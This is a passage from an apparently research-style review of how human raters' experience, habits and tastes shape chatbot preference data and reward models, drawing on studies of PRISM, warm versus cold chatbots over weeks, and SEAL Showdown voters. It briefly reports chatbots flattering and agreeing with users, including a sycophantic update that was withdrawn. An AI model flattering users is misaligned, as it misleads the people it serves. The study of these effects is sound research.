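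Choosing between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was also easy. The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, largely because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked. People who disagree about tone can still agree that an answer to the question is better than no answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the separate set of labellers shared the original labellers' finer preferences.

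Kirk and colleagues tested the influence of raters more directly. Their participants rated 21 chatbots. The researchers repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, used each group's ratings to pick one chatbot for everybody, and measured how highly other people had rated it. Groups of 10 were more likely to pick an unpopular chatbot than groups of 100. Groups of 100 men picked chatbots that suited the American sample less well than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample.

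Groups of 100 white participants picked chatbots that did at least as well with the sample as a whole but left non-white participants worse off, which a check of average satisfaction would have missed. No chatbot could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it. The experiment shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show whether experience does, because the researchers didn't group people by how much rating they had done. People also chose their own topics, which could account for some of the differences between groups.

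### Models that recognise the annotator

A model may learn to recognise its busiest contributors as well as absorb their average taste. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets of language questions written by crowdworkers. In two of them, a small number of people had written most of the questions.

In the first experiment, a language model received the writer's identity along with each question. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two datasets were under two points, and one of them could have been chance.

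They then removed the writers' identities and trained the model to guess which of the five most productive writers, if any, had written each question. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five writers. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for a person who had written 24% of the dataset. It scored below 0.5 on the third dataset, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples.

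Finally, they tested the model on questions written by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups of new writers.

To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out the questions of each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed to learn the writer's habits.

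These people wrote the model's input text, while raters usually only choose between responses. That may be why the nearest test on reward models, in which OpenAI held out one group of labellers at a time, found a drop of only 2.8 points. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the user's side of each conversation. A reward model could in principle learn to associate a prolific rater's preferences with her style of prompt, and so reflect them mainly when a prompt resembles hers. If so, users who write as she does would get responses suited to her, and her effect on everyone else would be smaller than her share of the labels suggests. Bai and colleagues didn't test for this. A test would require keeping each rater's conversations entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

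Reward models can also exaggerate raters' habits without identifying individual raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how features such as length relate to preferences. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with trained reward models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The researchers traced this to differences between the chosen and rejected responses in widely used training data. A mild habit among raters could therefore become stronger in the reward model, even before the chatbot's training amplifies it.

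### Raters who use chatbots, and what companies disclose

Paid raters can use chatbots to do some of their work. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants not to submit text written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues removed people from Community Alignment for pasting in explanations, or when they suspected that an AI tool had written them. They report more than 350 removals, but that total covers failures of every kind, so we can't tell from it how common chatbot use was.

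Their check also relied on written explanations, which they requested for 28% of the choices in the main phase. For the other choices, a rater could ask a chatbot which response was better and click on it, leaving no text to check. The label would then record the chatbot's preference as a human one. High pay gives raters a reason to work honestly and keep their jobs, but it also rewards anyone who uses a chatbot to finish more tasks without being caught.

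Developers of recent frontier models describe their raters much more vaguely. The categories that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose, such as workers from data platforms and experienced professionals, could cover a lawyer on her first day of rating or someone who has compared responses full time for three years. To judge whose tastes a reward model learned, an outsider would need to know at least how many raters there were, what share of the labels came from the busiest ones, and what instructions all the raters followed.

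## Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced judges of AI output

The most direct test of whether experienced raters want different things from a chatbot is to show the same pairs of responses to two groups who differ only in how much rating they have done.

### The missing test

In a strong version of this test, researchers would recruit people who had never rated AI outputs and randomly assign half of them to spend several weeks comparing chatbot responses for pay, without instructions about what makes a response good. The other half would do unrelated paid work, such as transcribing audio. Both groups would then judge the same new pairs of responses, including ones like the warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker. Random assignment would rule out selection, so any lasting gap between the groups' judgments would come from the rating work.

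A cheaper study would compare experienced raters with newcomers from the same vendor, matched on pay, country, age and instructions. It would show whether the two groups' preferences differ, though not whether the work had changed the experienced raters. A difference would be enough for a developer to conclude that the labels are skewed.

We found no published study that runs either version, although one may exist. The cheaper version would need about 1,560 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, such as 50% against 55%. If each person judged 50 pairs and the correlation between labels from the same person were 0.05, as in the earlier example, the design effect would be 3.45. Each group would then need about 108 people and 5,400 labels. Even at ten dollars a label, the labels for both groups would cost about $108,000, well below the $500,000 that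 Lambert gives for a small preference-data contract. Detecting a two-point gap would take nearly 700 people in each group.

Academic researchers mainly lack access to experienced raters with recorded rating histories. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier and asked them to compare four models. However, no first-time raters judged the same models, so the returning raters could not be compared with inexperienced ones.

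Published comparisons instead look at how much people use chatbots or how much they know about a subject.

### What heavy chatbot users notice

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. They started with five freelancers and 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four either didn't use chatbots or didn't use them for writing. On average, these four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, who did about as well.

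The five frequent users then judged another 240 articles. Some came from different models, and the researchers had altered others to make them harder to detect. By majority vote, the five misjudged only 1 of all 300 articles. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they must have had the skill before the study.

The experienced judges most often pointed to words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and to formulaic structures such as a vaguely optimistic ending. The non-users mistakenly took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

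Russell and colleagues' results are good evidence that some heavy users learn to recognise the patterns in chatbot writing. One participant's results suggest that this learning can be specific to particular models. This participant, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles with no false alarms, but caught only 80% of Claude's and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same set. However, three others who had never used Claude did not have this trouble.

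The frequent users also did different work from the non-users, including editing and copywriting. An editor who had never used ChatGPT might notice some of the same clichés. Because the researchers chose four of the five frequent users to resemble their best performer, the study can't show how common the skill is among heavy users. Even among these five, one person caught only 59% of the AI articles overall and none in the hardest set.

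Professional raters probably acquire the same skill, since they read chatbot responses all day. Russell and colleagues recruited participants through Upwork, where Anthropic found about half of its select workers. But they sorted participants only by how they used chatbots, and apparently didn't ask whether they had rated AI outputs.

### Recognising AI text and disliking it

None of these readers was asked which article they preferred. Someone who recognises the headings and the closing note about seeing a clinician as signs of a chatbot may still choose that answer about sleep because it covers more. Another person may find the same answer tedious without suspecting that a chatbot wrote it.

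Recognising AI writing is also less useful in a rater's job than in a detection test. A rater usually compares two chatbot responses, often from the same model. If both contain the familiar phrases, recognising them gives her no reason to prefer either. Her experience affects the label only when one response uses these phrases more than the other and she dislikes them.

People's general opinions of AI writing are a poor guide to how they judge a particular AI text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared scientific texts with AI-rewritten versions. They tended to prefer the AI versions, most clearly for clarity and excitement and by a small margin for authenticity, though some individuals clearly favoured the human originals. One group of participants expressed generally negative attitudes to AI writing, but their strategies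 for spotting it weren't very accurate. A rater who complains about AI writing may therefore still choose it when it isn't labelled.

### Chatbot use and people's ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to chatbot responses. About 28% of these participants said they were very familiar with language models, and 10% said they weren't familiar with them at all.

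Before chatting, participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Chen and colleagues checked whether people who valued a quality more also gave more credit to responses whose text seemed to have it. Neither familiarity nor frequency of use made a detectable difference to this match. The null result is weak, because the average match across all participants was itself indistinguishable from zero, which left little for experience to improve.

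Chen and colleagues also predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher, using features such as length, headings and relevance to the prompt, and were right 65.8% of the time. When they let the weight of each feature vary with participants' demographic traits and AI experience, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points. If heavy users had wanted something very different from other people, accuracy should have risen. But they didn't test experience on its own, and the model, which used many traits at once, may have fit chance patterns that hid a small real difference.

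Participants generally rated longer responses higher, but the strength of this preference varied. It averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If it follows a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses. Anyone could use the public data to check whether these participants were more likely to be heavy users.

Such a check would be limited because the models in PRISM were told to keep responses under 50 words, so participants rarely saw the long, heavily formatted answers that frequent users might be tired of.

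PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, and heavy users write different ones. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, asked 450 crowdworkers to use ChatGPT for a decision about a subject such as diet or public safety. Frequent ChatGPT users used fewer hedging words and changed their approach to prompting more often. Prior experience was also associated with different expectations of the conversation. In PRISM, length counted more in a response's favor when the prompt was longer. Heavy users could therefore favor long answers more or less than other people do simply because they write different prompts. Having everyone judge the same response pairs would remove this problem.

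Smaller studies have examined whether people with more chatbot experience rate chatbots higher or lower. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Gains*, randomly assigned programming students to learn about algorithms from either a standard chatbot or one with diagrams and fixed stages, and analysed 282 questionnaires. Among students with the standard chatbot, those who rarely used chatbots rated it lower than daily users did, by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale for adoption and 1.4 points for managing their learning. The paper reports no such gap for the visual version.

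The students weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots often, and people who like chatbots presumably use them more, so selection could easily explain the gap. The researchers also describe these comparisons as exploratory. Even if the gap is real, it may not affect a reward model, because a rater who gives every response an extra point still ranks them in the same order.

In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), people gave a depression-screening chatbot similar ratings whether or not they had used chatbots for mental health before. Of the 132 participants, all adults in Britain and China, 56 had done so. Their average ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the other 76 on any of four scales. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect a difference in perceived helpfulness only if it was at least about one point on the 0-to-10 scale. Almost all participants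 had also tried or heard of a general chatbot, so few were complete newcomers.

Experience of human care seemed to matter more. The 26 people who had received mental-health support rated the chatbot's recommendations as less helpful. The researchers suggest that these people were judging the chatbot by professional standards. However, this was one of 36 tests relating people's backgrounds to their ratings, and only two were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

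Frequent use doesn't seem to help people understand their own preferences either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to choose 15 times between two emails that an AI model could draft for them. Participants ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort an email would take to write. People who used AI more often were no better at identifying what drove their choices. Participants were choosing tasks for a chatbot rather than judging its responses, so the study doesn't show which responses they like. But it suggests that a developer can't find out whether veteran raters' tastes have changed just by asking them.

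### Trained writers and general readers

The largest gap is between judges with and without literary training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of acclaimed authors. Three AI models from 2024 did the same task, using a prompt with instructions and examples. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works.

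The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For each pair, the judges chose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

| Judgement | Odds ratio, writers | Odds ratio, general readers | Agreement, writers | Agreement, general readers |
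|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Match to the author's style, prompted AI | 0.16 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 5.42 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 16.65 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passage, and one below 1 favours the human passage. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. Because choosing one passage means rejecting the other, the ratio equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, which makes it look more extreme than the choices behind it. For writing quality, 0.13 means that the writers chose the prompted AI passage about 27% of the time, and 1.82 means that general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

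The two groups therefore tended to make opposite choices. In the earlier two-response calculation with a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot trained on the general readers' choices would produce the AI-style passage 95% of the time, while one trained on the writers' choices would almost never produce it.

The agreement columns give kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. General readers chose prompted AI more than half the time, while the writers mostly rejected it. Carelessness might explain why general readers hardly agreed with one another, but it can't reverse a preference. It would also have moved their choices closer to 50%, and after fine-tuning their choices were further from 50% than the writers' were. The groups had different tastes, although the low kappa shows that general readers also varied a great deal among themselves.

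The groups differed in more than literary training. The writers were aged 25 to 35 and had just attempted the same task. The human passages came from their peers, who had learned similar standards in similar programmes, so the writers may have been rewarding a style they shared with those peers.

Neither group was chosen for rating experience, and the general readers, who came from Prolific, may well have had more of it than the writers. Calling the writers "experienced raters" could therefore mislabel the less experienced group. The result is relevant to professional raters mainly where developers hire writers, such as the underemployed writers Bianet describes working as AI trainers. Their labels on fiction could push a chatbot away from what most readers like, even if they had never rated anything before.

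Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether passages that looked AI-written lost votes. They scored each passage with Pangram, a program that detects AI text. In the prompted condition, a one-unit rise in the score divided a passage's odds of winning the writers' vote on style by 6.3. General readers didn't penalise passages with higher scores.

The writers may have rejected these passages for reasons other than sounding like AI. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score does little more than separate AI passages from human ones. The factor of 6.3 is almost exactly the same preference for human writing as the odds ratio of 0.16, expressed the other way round. Any other weakness in the AI passages would have produced the same pattern. Features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the link between detection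 and preference.

Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages as AI-written. Both groups now preferred the AI passages for quality, with writers choosing them 58% of the time and general readers 70%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 31 percentage points to 12, which is still too large to be chance. The writers evidently disliked how the prompted models wrote, rather than AI text in general.

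Because both groups now leaned the same way, the choice of judges would affect a chatbot trained on their labels much less. The change also means that a gap measured between experts and other people on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results from 28 expert and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. Lay judges preferred AI writing in both conditions. These results appear to come from the same experiment as the earlier paper's, so they aren't an independent replication. The 82.7% is higher than the roughly 73% implied by the earlier paper's odds ratio, perhaps because the two papers use different counting methods.

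When giving their reasons in the follow-up, lay judges mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax. These explanations may partly reflect the vocabulary that writing programmes teach. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons for choosing a response closely matched their impressions of it but were only weakly related to measurable features such as length.

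Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred some AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some of these trained readers had therefore liked AI text without recognising it. The frequent users in Russell's study did recognise AI text, but they did not say whether they liked it.

### How often experts and users agree

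Fiction is an extreme case because readers can reasonably want different things from it. Experts and users may agree more on the many chatbot questions that have better and worse answers.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) compared votes by Chatbot Arena users with the judgments of four PhD students on some of the same pairs of responses to prompts that included images. Three of the students judged the same 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, the users' votes matched the students' 72% of the time, and the students matched one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

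A five-point gap could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100. It could also be because each user knew what she wanted from her own prompt, while the students had to guess. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time when asked again three days later. Slight preferences were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. By that standard, 72% agreement between strangers is high, and many of the VisionArena comparisons were probably easy.

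As with OpenAI's held-out labellers, the two groups could also have opposite preferences on a few comparisons even if the gap in agreement is small. Opposite preferences on one comparison in eleven would lower agreement from 77% to about 72%. If those comparisons were always between a long answer and a short one, reward models trained on the two groups' choices would learn different preferences about length.

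The two groups also ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. But the models ranged from leading commercial systems to much weaker open ones, so many of the pairs were as easy to rank as InstructGPT and GPT-3.

The students differed from the users in academic training and in judging responses to other people's questions. Chou and colleagues didn't compare how much rating the two groups had done, and a regular visitor to the site could easily have judged more chatbot responses than any of the students.

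## Trials in which the same people rate a chatbot for weeks

A few research teams have given people a chatbot and collected their ratings after each conversation for days or weeks. Unlike comparisons between groups, these trials show whether people's opinions of a chatbot change as they get used to it. But the participants rated a chatbot they were talking to themselves, so their task differed from a professional rater's.

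### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk also led the work on PRISM. The team recruited 2,028 British adults through Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and paid them £12 an hour to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

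A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a similar list, called a steering vector, to make warm, friend-like replies more likely than cold, formal ones. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model's replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder.

The researchers made five versions of the chatbot this way and randomly assigned each participant to one of them for the whole month. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomized whether each participant discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Remembering earlier conversations made no difference to the ratings.

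After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, people with a warm version rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold version rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the other half came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

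Selective dropout is an unlikely explanation, because 91% of the people who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between versions.

In psychology, habituation is the weakening of a response with repetition. Because helpfulness ratings held steady, Kirk and colleagues conclude that people habituated to the charm of the warm versions but kept judging their usefulness in the same way. However, participants found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful on average, so the warm versions had no advantage in helpfulness that habituation could have reduced. Helpfulness ratings also didn't hold steady in conversations about personal matters, where they fell by 0.28 points per session relative to conversations about policy.

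The engagingness ratings could also have converged without any change in taste. Each participant used only one version, and someone who has talked to a jokey chatbot for weeks may come to see jokes as normal and give them a middling score. If she then saw a cold reply beside a warm one, she might choose the warm one as readily as on the first day.

One result counts against this explanation. Every week, participants also rated the chatbot on a scale from tool to friend. The warm versions scored 14 points closer to "friend" on average, and this perception didn't change significantly over the month. People evidently kept noticing the warmth while enjoying it less. But participants first gave this rating at the end of the first week, when they could already have adjusted somewhat, and they didn't compare the versions side by side at the end of the trial.

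### Liking a chatbot and wanting to return to it

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can want something more while liking it less.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster among people with warmer versions of the chatbot, even as those versions became less engaging. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it partly reflects the end of the study. Participants' inclination to seek companionship from AI in future also rose by 6 points more among those with warm versions than among those with cold ones.

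The trial ended with a behavioural test in which the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Some 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. However, the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random, and many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot.

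For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot rose over the month while liking for it fell. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of each trend, so this figure includes people whose feelings hardly changed. A more informative comparison is between the groups, where one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

A preference label measures something close to liking, since the rater picks the reply she prefers and moves on to the next pair. How often users come back is closer to a measure of wanting. A developer who trained a chatbot on return visits could therefore make it warmer even as its regular users enjoyed the warmth less.

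### Agreement, advice and familiarity

Other kinds of appeal may last longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, many of which involved doing something unwise.

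People felt more understood by both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable one. Their other ratings, such as how good they felt afterwards, stayed flat or declined slightly. In the British trial, people felt less understood over time, especially by the warmer versions.

The trials can't establish that people tire of warmth but not of agreement, because the steering vector that made the British chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic in tests. The trials also used different models, and half the British participants were discussing policy. Still, the American results give no reason to think that experience protects raters against flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

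In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one. These choices reflected first impressions. Repeating the experiment with people who had used the chatbots for three weeks would have shown whether the preference lasts.

Familiarity can also raise ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people got relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants rated it more competent and more useful each day and felt closer to it, whether or not it used personal information about them. They didn't rate its responses as more appropriate, so they weren't giving higher scores to everything. But the analysis left out the roughly 10% who started but didn't finish, and five days may cover only the period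 in which people are learning what a chatbot can do.

Users also change how they talk to a chatbot. *PAIR* (2026) describes a two-week test of an emotional-support agent in which people wrote less each day and rated the agent as slightly more helpful. Their ratings of its warmth showed no clear trend. Some had learned to state their feelings explicitly or to open briefly and wait for a question. One participant couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. A professional rater who writes her own prompts could improve in the same way, and her later labels would then compare replies to better prompts.

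The evidence on warmth is also mixed. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot, people became slightly less willing to follow the advice as the days went by, but their willingness fell less with the empathetic version than with the unempathetic one.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured choices instead of ratings. In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

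The change depended on what people had talked about. Interest in AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 among those who could talk about anything, but it barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and excluded many for missing tasks or using the chatbot too little. Before the study began, 31.6% of the people analysed in the personal-topic group would already have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% in the impersonal-topic group. Random assignment rarely leaves a gap that large, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choices, which partly addresses this problem.

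In two other experiments by the same team, a single conversation affected whom people wanted to talk to next. Participants described an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. They were choosing between an AI and a person, so the result is weak evidence of which of two chatbot replies they would prefer.

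### First impressions or lasting approval

Kirk and colleagues argue that developers collect preferences when warmth is most appealing. Labels based on single interactions would then overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. Experienced raters may no longer respond to the warmth that appeals to newcomers, which would make their labels better or worse depending on what the developer wants to predict.

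A newcomer's label is the better guide to what someone wants if she opens a chatbot only once, the night before a presentation. If the warm reply calms her, it doesn't matter that she would find it cloying by the twentieth time. A rater who has already tired of the opening sentence may better predict the opinion of someone who brings the chatbot a problem every working day. But a full-time rater may have read far more such openings than even this user ever will, and may dislike them more than the user does.

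Suppose the ratings of each version in the British trial had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess. A random user of a warm version would then give a higher engagingness rating than a random user of a cold version 62% of the time in the first session and 54.5% in the twentieth. If raters' choices between replies followed the same percentages, the earlier two-response calculation with a penalty weight of 0.1 would produce a chatbot that was warm 99% of the time using the first-session percentage and 86% using the twentieth-session one. After a month of exposure, raters' choices would still train the chatbot to be warm, but less strongly. If the warm version's lead in engagingness kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

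Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on first impressions may explain why chatbots are already so sociable. They had a language model score the warmth of replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that it rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. This fits their explanation, but companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose.

The British participants each talked to one chatbot about their own concerns or opinions for 100 to 200 minutes in total over four weeks. A professional rater could spend that long in a single morning comparing replies, often from several models and sometimes to other people's prompts. She may tire of stock phrases sooner because she sees so many, or she may never find them appealing because nobody is comforting her. Survey panels offer little evidence about which is more likely, since their members also wait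 weeks between questionnaires.

### When the thing a rater looks for becomes rare

An older line of research is closer to rating work, because participants make hundreds of quick judgements in a row. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who kept seeing the same mixture didn't change their judgements.

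The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to stay consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue. People also saw milder faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

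Something similar could happen to a rater who flags rude replies. As the chatbot improves and openly rude replies become rare, she may start flagging ones that are merely brusque. She might accept the blunt reply to the panicking speaker in her first week but flag it in her third month. This would work against habituation, though a rater who sees mostly warm replies might experience both effects, finding warmth less charming and bluntness ruder than before.

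How much this affects a reward model depends on the kind of label. A rater who becomes stricter about both replies in a pair will usually still prefer the same one. But her yes-or-no labels, such as safety flags or rubric criteria, can change, because they depend on whether a reply meets a standard that has changed.

Feedback can reverse the direction of the shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. People told after each answer whether it was right called fewer of them blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes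 are false alarms. A rater whose vendor constantly corrects her might therefore start missing rare faults, while one who gets no corrections might start seeing too many.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) followed such a shift into trained models. On a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images, 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in one in five of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers to give participants feedback, and varied how many of these showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images did, instead of 50%, people missed more cancerous cells in the unlabelled images, which were the same for everyone.

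Pooling the answers of nine people didn't remove the bias. In the 20% condition, pooled yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. The experiment shows that a change in the labellers' standard can persist through both averaging and training, although the task had right answers and the models weren't reward models.

It is less clear whether such shifts last or affect matters of taste. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe a leading explanation, that people judge each item partly by its rank among those they have recently seen. That would also fit the British participants who came to like a cold chatbot more after using only that one. But Albrecht and Spektor note that researchers don't know whether the change outlasts the run of items that caused it, and that it appears in judgements of women's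 body size but not men's. If it fades overnight, a rater would start each day with her old standard.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) includes a small check that comes close to the question of stock phrases. Two annotators marked whether they found a rhetorical habit in research papers annoying, and the researchers hid repeated items among the new ones to see whether the annotators' standards had drifted. One annotator's standard stayed level after an early period. The other marked 5.6% of items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator apparently didn't grow more irritated with each example. The hidden repeats couldn't settle whether the standard had moved, since only two of the 80 changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way.

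## Votes and feedback from people using chatbots

Some people judge a chatbot's replies while using it for their own questions, such as about a presentation or insomnia. They have no assigned prompts or grading guide, so their choices should be closer to ordinary users' choices than a contractor's would be. But they decide whether to vote, and one large platform draws its voters from a paid rating workforce.

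### Professional raters in their own chats

The data vendor Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a public ranking of chatbots, in September 2025. Its voters are contributors on Outlier, the platform where Scale pays people to produce and rate training data. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), contributors can use leading models for free in an app called Playground. The app occasionally shows them two replies to their latest message, one from the model they are using and one from another, with the models' names hidden. They can pick either reply, mark both as good or both as bad, or skip the comparison before seeing it. Voting is optional, and free access is the only reward Gu mentions.

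Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports a median voter age of 31, with 58.2% of voters under 35 and 7.4% aged 55 or over. It classes 88.6% as college graduates and more than half as holding an advanced or professional degree. Both education figures are probably too high, because the "college" group includes current students and the "professional" group can include people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Even so, the voters are young and well educated, much like the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT.

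They also prefer long replies. Replies that were 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale's regression found that voters favoured length and rich formatting even after it allowed for each model's overall strength, so longer replies didn't seem to win only because better models write more. This is evidence against the idea that paid rating generally makes people sick of long, heavily formatted answers, since that effect should show in this workforce. The evidence is weak, though, because Scale didn't separate veterans from newcomers or compare either group with the public.

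About 60% of the voters took part in three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of all comparisons. Scale concludes that Showdown serves casual users, not enthusiasts, but it counted only votes in Playground. Someone who has compared replies on Outlier full time for two years but votes only twice in Playground appears in these figures as a casual user, as does a new contributor who hasn't done any paid rating yet. Scale presumably has the payment records to tell them apart, but its report doesn't use them.

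Scale sells its contributors' work to AI developers, so it benefits if customers accept these voters' preferences as the public's. Gu criticises rival leaderboards for relying on hobbyists and presents Showdown's voters as real people with everyday needs. Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, but its promise to withhold similar data covers only the most recent 60 days. Other companies could therefore train reward models on preferences like those of Playground's users.

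### How votes are spread across voters

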